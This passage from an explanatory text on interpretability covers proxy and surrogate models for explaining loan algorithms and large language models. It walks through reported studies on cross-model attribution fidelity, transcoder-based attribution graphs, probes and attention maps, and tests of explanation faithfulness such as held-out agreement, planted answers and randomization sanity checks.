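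Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the target directly. Suppose the question is whether small changes in one feature, up to a size δ, ever move the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, then n random queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report one that isn't there. With L = 1, a 5 percent change in the feature and a 1 percent change in the output, five queries give a probability of about 92 percent. The cost rises steeply when features change together. For ten at once, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90 percent.

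Many questions take far less work to answer. Anyone allowed to query the lender and its rival could tell them apart by entering one applicant with a steady income and high debt, whereas no amount of averaging over Shapley values would distinguish them.

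## Using proxies to explain large language models

A large language model takes a text and returns a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and running again. Suppose the lender replaces its form with a letter from each applicant, gives the letter to a language model, and tells it to answer "true" if the lender should approve the loan and "false" if it should refuse. The language model is now the target algorithm, and an explanation has to show how a letter leads to "true" or "false".

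### Text, costs and closed weights

The analyst first has to choose what counts as a feature, since the parts of a letter could be words, sentences or paragraphs. Removing a part of a letter is simpler than removing a value from a table, because a language model accepts a shorter text and the analyst doesn't have to fill the gap. But the shortened letter may be unlike anything people write. And if a letter mentions the applicant's job twice, deleting only one mention may not change the model's output.

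For a choice between two words, a convenient score is the log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false)

where x is the text. It is positive when "true" is more probable. If a letter gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.2, the log-odds are log 4, or about 1.39. If deleting the sentence about a steady income changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the log-odds fall to −0.85. The sentence's attribution is the difference, about 2.23.

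Every query costs money. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 texts with LIME, at 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that rate, deleting each sentence of a ten-sentence letter in turn would take eleven queries and cost about two cents. LIME and Kernel SHAP need far more queries because they remove parts in many combinations.

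Most users also can't see a commercial model's parameters, or weights. They use the model through an API, a connection that accepts text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because these return no probabilities. Many researchers therefore study an *open* model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also hold for a closed one.

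### One model standing in for another

Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested that hope on eleven models: four from Meta's Llama family, four from Alibaba's Qwen family, two GPT models from OpenAI and one Gemini model from Google. They used BoolQ, a collection of passages, each paired with a yes-or-no question. They deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time, including the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions across 3,270 prompts.

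They compared the models at three levels. *Prediction fidelity* is agreement on the log-odds. *Attribution fidelity* is agreement on how much each deletion changes the log-odds. *Mechanistic fidelity* is agreement on quantities inside the models, which they could measure for only five of the eleven. They usually measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's.

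Across the 55 pairs, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered median attribution fidelity to 0.168.

Random variation explains little of this shortfall. Some hosted models return slightly different probabilities each time, but repeated runs showed that even the noisiest pair could still have reached an agreement of 0.913. Some of the agreement is trivial, because deleting the question moves most models away from whatever answer they gave. To measure this, the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences that had the same role and position in prompts with the same answers, and an agreement of 0.175 remained. For sentences from the passages alone, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models respond alike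 to some of what a passage contains, but far from all of it.

Two models can give the same answers to the lender's letters for different reasons. If the lender's model responds to a steady income, and an open model responds to the northern address that always appears with it, the two agree on every letter in the files. But deleting the sentence about income changes only the answer from the lender's model. An analyst who used the open model as a proxy would wrongly tell a refused applicant that the address caused the refusal.

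The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is nevertheless a poor measure of how often this happens. Suppose two models give log-odds of about 2 when the correct answer is "true" and about −2 when it is "false", each with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. If both answers are equally common, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so r² is 0.64, even though the models agree on nothing except the answer. Attributions aren't inflated in this way, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels the part that depends only on the correct answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each answer.

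| Prompts compared | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap shrinks or disappears within a single answer, and it reverses when both models are right. The attribution fidelity scores, which never rise above 0.56, are better evidence against treating similar models as interchangeable. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy, because the pairs that ranked high on it also tended to rank high on attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

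Similarity inside the models was an even worse guide. A language model's *attention* weights set how much information it draws from each earlier position in a text. Average attention agreed closely among the five open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in another model's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002. Measuring attention requires access to the model's weights, while anyone with a suitable API can delete text, yet attention was much less informative than deletions about the effect of removing text. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion".

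Geometry offers a partial explanation. Just before its output, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, z. The log-odds are z · v, where v is a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false". If deleting a sentence changes the state by Δz, then

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and v. The open models agreed well on how far a deletion moved the state (0.843) but poorly on cos θ (0.201). Even the agreement on distance came largely from deleting instructions, which moves every model's state a long way. For passage sentences it was 0.599.

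For some prompts, however, one model is a good proxy for another. Chlenski and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly the answer of an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the other prompts. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63 percent of the time in the top third. An analyst can produce the ranking without querying GPT-4o. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help.

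This approach is least reliable where an explanation matters most. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40 to 49 percent of the time, even in the top third. Matches were also less common for "false" answers, which often depend on something the passage doesn't mention. Both problems apply when a refused applicant suspects a mistake.

Agreement also depends on the type of perturbation. In another test, the researchers reworded the instructions instead of deleting sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but the rewording changed their log-odds in almost unrelated ways, with an average r² below 0.1.

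### Cheap models as explainers of expensive ones

Liu and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. They ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on a cheap language model and used the resulting explanations for an expensive one. They report that these explanations kept over 90 percent of the fidelity of explanations made from the expensive model itself, and that for GPT-4o they cost 9.5 percent as much.

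Fidelity was measured by altering each text many times and counting how often the simple model inside the explanation gave the same answer as the expensive model. For sentences expressing positive or negative opinions, LIME's simple model agreed with GPT-4o on 91.7 percent of altered copies when fitted to GPT-4o, and on 89.6 percent when fitted to Qwen 2.5-7B. For multiple-choice exam questions, the figures were 88.0 and 80.8 percent. "Over 90 percent" is the second figure in each pair divided by the first, so it can describe an explanation that disagrees with GPT-4o on nearly a fifth of the copies.

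The method includes two checks. Before using a cheap model for a task, Liu and colleagues make both kinds of explanation for a sample of texts and calculate

d = q(cheap) − 0.9 × q(expensive)

for each text, where q is the explanation's fidelity to the expensive model. They keep adding texts until a 95 percent confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above or entirely below zero. The cheap model passes only if the interval is above zero, and it fails if the matter is still undecided after 50 texts. Then, for each new text, they check whether both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they pay for an explanation from the expensive model.

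The task-level check had an average precision of 98.9 percent, so it rarely passed a model that should have failed, but it rejected up to a quarter of the suitable ones. The 9.5 percent cost is the average for cheap models that users run on their own computers, which the researchers count as free. That cost covers the first check and the texts on which the models disagree. At API prices, the average cost with the best cheap models is about 13 percent, and 21 percent for the exam questions.

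Explanations computed from cheaper proxy models were good enough to guide changes to GPT-4o's prompts. Prompts often include worked examples, and Liu and colleagues used Kernel SHAP to find examples that GPT-4o could do without. For chemistry questions, proxy explanations let them remove 41 percent of the examples while GPT-4o kept at least nine tenths of its performance. Explanations computed from GPT-4o itself let them remove 49 percent, and random deletion 29 percent. In another test, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying opinions fell below 80 percent. Removing the examples that proxy explanations marked as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0 percent, compared with 94.2 percent using explanations from GPT-4o.

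These results are compatible with the low attribution fidelity in the BoolQ study, because predicting answers is easier than matching the size of each effect. The steady-income rule, for example, would have perfect fidelity to the lender's original formula by Liu and colleagues' measure, even though it gives low debt no importance.

The checks account for more of the difference. Liu and colleagues discard unsuitable models and texts with conflicting answers, while the 0.451 figure covers every pair of models. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only prompts that both models answered correctly, median attribution fidelity rose to 0.586, still well short of 1. A screened cheap model is therefore a reasonable way to shorten a prompt, but someone who has to tell an applicant which sentence led to a refusal should test that sentence by deleting it and querying the model that made the decision.

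Both studies explained models from 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues expect small models to be worse proxies on tasks that need difficult reasoning, but they did not test this.

### A substitute built from the model's own parts

Someone who has the weights can build a proxy from the model itself. Most language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP processes the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running total that later layers take as input. Researchers have long found an MLP's individual units, called neurons, hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts.

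Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with more readable substitutes called *transcoders*. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to reproduce its output using a very large number of units, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers call these units "features", though they are parts of the substitute and not of the input. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as responding to the word "digital". In the *cross-layer* version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

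Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y is an MLP's output, ŷ is the transcoder's version of it, and the sum runs over the layers. This is the same compromise between agreement and simplicity as in fitting a small tree to the lender's scores, except that the substitute has to match the target layer by layer.

A *replacement model* is the original model with its MLPs swapped out. It takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, so it is a surrogate model that could write text itself. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

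To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the factors by which it rescales its internal numbers, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They then hold the attention and rescaling fixed and add the recorded differences back as *error terms*, so that the local model's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt.

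The error term guarantees the match, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The lender's linear fit, 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b, gives the applicant with both advantages 0.85 instead of 0.9, and an error term of 0.05 corrects this. But if the analyst keeps the error term and removes low debt, the corrected fit gives 0.7, which is further from the true score of 0.6 than the uncorrected fit's 0.65. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise says that the local model of a language model behaves identically to the original only on the given input.

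Error terms can also hide much of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost everything they found at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find where the refusal began. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another circuit-tracing method in which removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, so the readable part depended on a remainder nobody had interpreted.

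Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. Researchers draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate.

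Across many features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of suppressing the first feature. The local model predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later but much worse many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs may be accurate only at a coarse level.

Holding attention fixed leaves out another part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the letter beside the correct year, but not how the model selected that year. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has since described a way to break attention down as well. OpenMOSS, a research group, goes further and replaces attention with Lorsa, which has many simple units, few of them active at once, and was introduced in *Towards Understanding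 the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, made the resulting graphs available for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to a model that also accepts images.

More recent replacement models can match their originals much more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but used 50 prompts for each stage of a narrow task. This figure therefore isn't comparable with the 50 percent that Ameisen and colleagues measured on varied, deliberately difficult text.

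Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether transcoders are the best substitute. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B and trained a simple linear correction for their combined output. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than a transcoder-based replacement did, but it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the internal match without affecting what the model writes. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures, but they did not add a correction.

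Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of most of the 13 published transcoders they examined, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity. When they retrained transcoders from different random starting points, about 94 percent of the copies reappeared in the smallest one, compared with about 9 percent of the other features. A graph built from the other features may therefore change when someone retrains the transcoder, even though the target model stays the same. Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases.

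### Probes and attention maps

Probes and attention maps also require access to the model's internals, but neither can answer a prompt, so they are closer to importance measures than to surrogate models. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers inside the model. A researcher could train one on the lender's model to detect whether a letter mentions a steady income. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the lender's files, northern addresses and income always occur together, so a probe for northern addresses could succeed even if the model responds only to income.

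A probe can score well on a part of the model that mainly responds to something else. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for a single neuron that could detect it. The neurons they selected had an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases.

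Some newer tools for reading internal states produce text. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's research announcements, lists a method from May 2026 that trains Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. The text describes that state but does not replace the model's answer.

An *attention map* shades each part of a text according to the attention it receives. A model has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, so the researcher has to choose how to combine them. Chlenski and colleagues tried the average, the maximum, and a method called rollout that follows attention from layer to layer. Rollout's results were almost unrelated to those of the other two, with an r² of at most 0.054, so two maps made from the same model and the same letter could highlight different sentences.

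Attention partly indicates how large a sentence's effect is. For passage sentences, average attention in one model accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, or 11 percent after the researchers adjusted for longer sentences receiving more attention. But attention weights are never negative, so they don't show the direction of the effect. If the lender's model gave the most attention to a sentence about an old debt, the attention map would look the same whether that sentence had helped the applicant or led to the refusal.

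## Checking the proxy against the algorithm

Attention maps that highlight different sentences can look equally convincing, so analysts have to test a proxy against the target algorithm. They can compare a surrogate model's outputs with the algorithm's. Importance measures and salience maps produce no outputs to compare, so they need other tests.

### Agreement on held-out inputs

To test a surrogate g, the analyst gives g and the target f the same inputs and compares their outputs. The inputs should be *held out* (not used to fit the surrogate), because a surrogate may match only the cases it was fitted to. They should also come from the population the explanation is about. The broker, for example, should test on people like the broker's clients.

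*Decision agreement* is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same decision. *Mean squared error* is the average of [f(x) − g(x)]², and its square root is a typical error in the same units as the score. R², which was 0.967 for the lender's linear fit, is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of g) / (variance of f's scores)

The R² between the surrogate's scores and the algorithm's is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if the surrogate does no better than giving everyone the algorithm's average score, and negative if it does worse.

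All three can look good when the surrogate fails for a minority. Suppose a larger lender has 1,000 held-out applicants, of whom 900 are employees and 100 are self-employed. Its algorithm scores half of each group 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A surrogate copies every employee's score exactly but gives every self-employed applicant 0.5, which counts as an approval.

| Group | Applicants | Mean squared error | R² | Decision agreement |
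|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Self-employed | 100 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.90 | 95% |

This surrogate explains nothing about self-employed applicants, and it wrongly predicts approval for all 50 of them that the algorithm refuses. An analyst who reports only the bottom row will probably miss this and call the surrogate good. Reporting each group separately exposes the problem if the analyst knows which groups to look at. If not, the analyst may be able to find the group by sorting the test cases by error and looking for what the worst ones have in common. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging any region where a global surrogate is unreliable.

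Decision agreement is also misleading when one decision is rare. If a lender refuses five applicants in 100, and a surrogate also refuses five but picks the wrong ones, the two still agree on 90. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, use the Matthews correlation coefficient for such cases. Let A be the number of applicants both approve, R the number both refuse, and m and n the numbers for the two kinds of disagreement. The coefficient is

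(A × R − m × n) / √[(A + m)(A + n)(R + m)(R + n)]

It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here A = 90, R = 0 and m = n = 5, which gives −0.05.

None of these measures uses the true outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. Eshbaugh presents this as a limit of fidelity-based explanations. It is a limit for anyone who wants to learn what drives insurance costs, but less of a problem for someone explaining the network. A linear surrogate can fall that far below the direct linear fit only if most of the network's error follows a linear pattern,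 and a faithful surrogate ought to copy that error.

### Local surrogates, realistic perturbations and stability

For a local surrogate, the test inputs should be close to the case it explains. Burger's study shows how much this matters. In its first experiment, the target was a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each one, he fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to 3,000 perturbed copies and tested it on 4,500 others.

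He also computed a *skill* score, 1 − D(g)/D(r), where D(g) is the surrogate's mean squared error and D(r) is the error of a simple reference, here a constant guess. If the constant is the average output over the test inputs, skill equals R².

| Distance from the explained case | Share of test inputs | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
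| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates' overall error was about half their error near the explained cases, because most of the test inputs were far from those cases. At the explained cases, the surrogates' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

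These numbers are weak evidence of how large the errors of local surrogates usually are. All 50 cases lay on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fastest, and the fitting gave nearby copies no extra weight, whereas LIME would have. The numbers do show that an average over a neighbourhood can be a poor guide to its centre.

In a second experiment, Burger tested whether perturbed copies are realistic. He took five features from American census records, including capital gains and capital losses, and made 5,000 copies of each of 250 people's records by adding random noise. About 73 percent of the copies broke a physical rule, usually because a gain or loss was negative. For someone with no gains or losses, random noise makes each of the two entries negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three copies out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between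 features did no better, but copies drawn from similar real records broke no rules.

Preserving correlations did reduce the share of copies that were possible but unusual. For two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.998, 66 percent of copies were unusual compared with real records when the noise was independent, and 12 percent were when the noise kept the correlation. For two weakly correlated measurements, the share was about 7 percent with either kind of noise. An analyst therefore needs to check separately for impossible and improbable inputs. The presence of either kind does not prove that a surrogate is inaccurate. An explanation of how a lender treats real applicants should not depend mostly on its algorithm's output for impossible ones, but someone testing how an algorithm handles strange inputs may want both kinds.

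The third experiment measured stability, with a random forest trained on six census features as the target. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogate to several kinds of sample and tested each fit on the 50 held-out people most similar to that person. The table below compares four kinds of sample. "Top feature changed" means that the feature with the largest weight differed from the one in the first row.

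| Samples used for fitting | Mean squared error | Error at the explained case | Top feature changed | Unusual samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | n/a | 4.2% |
| Similar real records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| The same records with every feature shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own perturbations | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

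Shuffling the features barely changed the surrogate's fidelity, but it changed the most important feature for one person in five. Even drawing a new sample in the same way changed it for one in twelve. Two surrogates can therefore predict the target about equally well but rank different features as most important for the same decision. Burger points out that neither is automatically wrong, since a linear model of a curved function describes different aspects of it depending on the samples. The low-debt weight in the lender's local fits varied for the same reason.

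LIME's own perturbations did worse than the other methods on every measure. But the test favoured the other methods because they drew their samples from real records like the ones used for testing. LIME's samples also differed from theirs in several ways, so Burger does not attribute the gap to any one difference.

To check stability, an analyst can repeat the fit with new samples and count how often the main reason changes. If it changes often, the explanation should not name a single main reason, however high the fidelity. Burger recommends reporting fidelity, realism and stability separately, because combining them would require assuming how much each one matters. Fidelity scores also depend on honest reporting, since an operator can make a proxy look harmless while the algorithm discriminates.

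### Behaviour on new kinds of input

A surrogate can match the algorithm on held-out inputs and still fail to predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, because held-out inputs usually resemble the ones used for fitting. People often want an explanation so that they can anticipate the algorithm's behavior in those unfamiliar situations.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires remembering which bracket is still open. The researchers then simplified the lists of numbers that the second layer compares when it assigns attention, keeping only the few dimensions in which the numbers varied most. They checked whether the simplified model made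 the same predictions as the original.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost always right. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar patterns.

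Another simplification, which gave all the attention to a single position in the string, failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original well on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time. A proxy can therefore match the original on one kind of new input but not on another.

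Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained only on Java to predict the next character of computer code. When they simplified one attention head (one of a layer's sets of attention weights) at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head cut the match on those words to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no such gap. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time, so the size of the effect in large models remains unknown.

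Surrogates of ordinary tabular models can fail in the same way. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that range and in the highest-income tenth, but 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth. Part of the drop may be due to the measure, since R² falls when the network's outputs vary less within a group, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. Stable fidelity also does not show that the network is still accurate. In the highest-income tenth, the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, while the surrogate's fidelity barely changed.

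One reason for such failures is that a proxy can produce the same outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a target that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. He trained transcoders, which are readable substitutes for a network's layers, to imitate it. They normally learned the correct method, with one unit for positive values and another for negative values in each position. But when one repeated list made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder added a unit, absent from the target, that recognised that list and produced its answer in one step. This shortcut lowered the training penalty for active units, because one unit replaced three. Training the transcoder to match the target's slopes as well as its outputs removed most of the problem in this example. Olah calls the note very preliminary.

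*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar failure in the type of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs. In a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. Its outputs still matched the network's, but a graph drawn from it would leave out the intermediate steps.

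A partial remedy is to adjust the proxy for each new kind of input. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested transcoders for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on unfamiliar text. Substituting a fixed transcoder changed the model's prediction loss by 0.020 on company filings and by 0.047 on an adversarial test set. The paper's method adapts the transcoder to the new text without retraining it. For GPT-2, this method beat the alternatives on all three measures of faithfulness in every test.

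*Position* (2026) argues that explanations validated only on the data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing them on new inputs where the supposed mechanism still applies but the competing shortcuts do not. For the lender, these would be applicants with a steady income who live south of the river, for whom the steady-income and address rules predict different decisions.

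### Planted answers

An importance ranking produces no outputs that analysts can compare with f's. They can instead apply the importance measure to an algorithm whose workings they already know. They might write a formula that uses income and ignores the address, then calculate each feature's importance from the formula's inputs and outputs alone. If the address gets any importance, the measure has failed, unless the analysts wanted it to count indirect influence.

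For images, Lin and colleagues used an adversarial patch, a small picture designed to make a classifier report a particular object wherever the patch appears. When the patch changes the classifier's answer, the cause is known, and a good explanation should highlight the patch. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the patch and the highlighted region by the total area the two cover. If the patch covers 100 pixels and the method highlights 150, of which 75 are on the patch, the score is 75/175, or 0.43. LIME had the lowest scores and GSInquire the highest, as in their test of removing highlighted regions. Several of the researchers worked at DarwinAI, a company that sells explanation tools, so independent replication would be useful.

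Planted answers can also show that a high R² is not enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders. A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds the numbers inside a layer from a small set of active units, and researchers hope each unit will correspond to one concept. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known components, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 units to find them.

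Three of the four designs tested rebuilt the data with an R² of about 0.67 but found almost none of the 3,200 components, and one of these designs found just three. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some components were much rarer than others, as in real language models, all four designs reached an R² of 0.71. TopK then found 43 percent of the components, while the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Someone choosing between the designs by R² would have had no reason to prefer TopK.

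A method that passes on a simple planted case may still fail on a complicated algorithm. Failing the simple case is more informative than passing it, because a method that fails there is unlikely to do better on a harder case.

### Removing features, with and without retraining

Removal tests use the real algorithm. The analyst removes the features a method ranks highest and checks whether the output changes more than when random features are removed. Sarpong and Commey describe the reverse procedure, an *insertion curve*, which starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in order of importance. With a good ranking, the output rises quickly. For the applicant with both advantages, adding income first takes the score from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.9, while adding low debt first takes it from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.9.

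Blacking out an image's most important pixels makes it unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network may change its answer because of the black patches themselves. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed removing the features from the training data as well and training new models. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied this test, called remove-and-retrain, to its own salience maps. The researchers deleted growing shares of each training image, starting with the pixels their maps ranked highest, and trained new classifiers on what was left. The maps passed the test because the classifiers' accuracy fell by a large amount.

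Retraining solves one problem but produces a different model from the one the analyst wants to explain. If the lender deletes income from its files and retrains, the new model can use the address instead and decide exactly as before. The test would then give income no importance, as would shuffling income only among applicants with the same address. An analyst explaining f should remove inputs without retraining, preferably replacing them with realistic values.

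### Randomizing the algorithm

A different test is to damage the algorithm deliberately. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the salience maps before and after. In their second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A method fails either test if its maps stay much the same.

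Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses a network's last image-processing layer to highlight regions. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained network. The maps looked convincing because people expect to see an object's outlines highlighted.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in its maps, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution had changed little. But the signs of the attributions became random almost at once, so the maps no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the answer. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the persistent outlines to the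 step that multiplies by the input, the same step that gives black pixels no attribution when the baseline is black. They also found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

The strongest criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score on a common version of the test, because two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common. Noisy methods, such as plain gradients, therefore score better on the test. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and checked whether the maps predicted the effect, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

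They also showed that a faithful map should not change completely when a network's later layers are randomized. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, no change to the later layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map gives the grass no importance before or after randomization. Some networks also have connections that bypass the randomized layers, and their outputs change less than one might expect. Several of these researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that does poorly on the randomization test, but their proof about noise does not depend on that.

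The verdict can also depend on how the analyst measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. Compared as wholes, the maps from before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963 out of 1, which looks like a clear failure because the map seems to have barely changed. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is more informative, because smooth maps without negative values get a high cosine similarity almost automatically.

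A test result is harder to dismiss when different measures agree. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures for the SplitLRP method after randomizing the last three layers of a network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes later versions of the randomization test that also randomize from the input end or average over slightly altered inputs. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' objections, the test is best used to reject methods whose maps hardly change, not to rank the rest.

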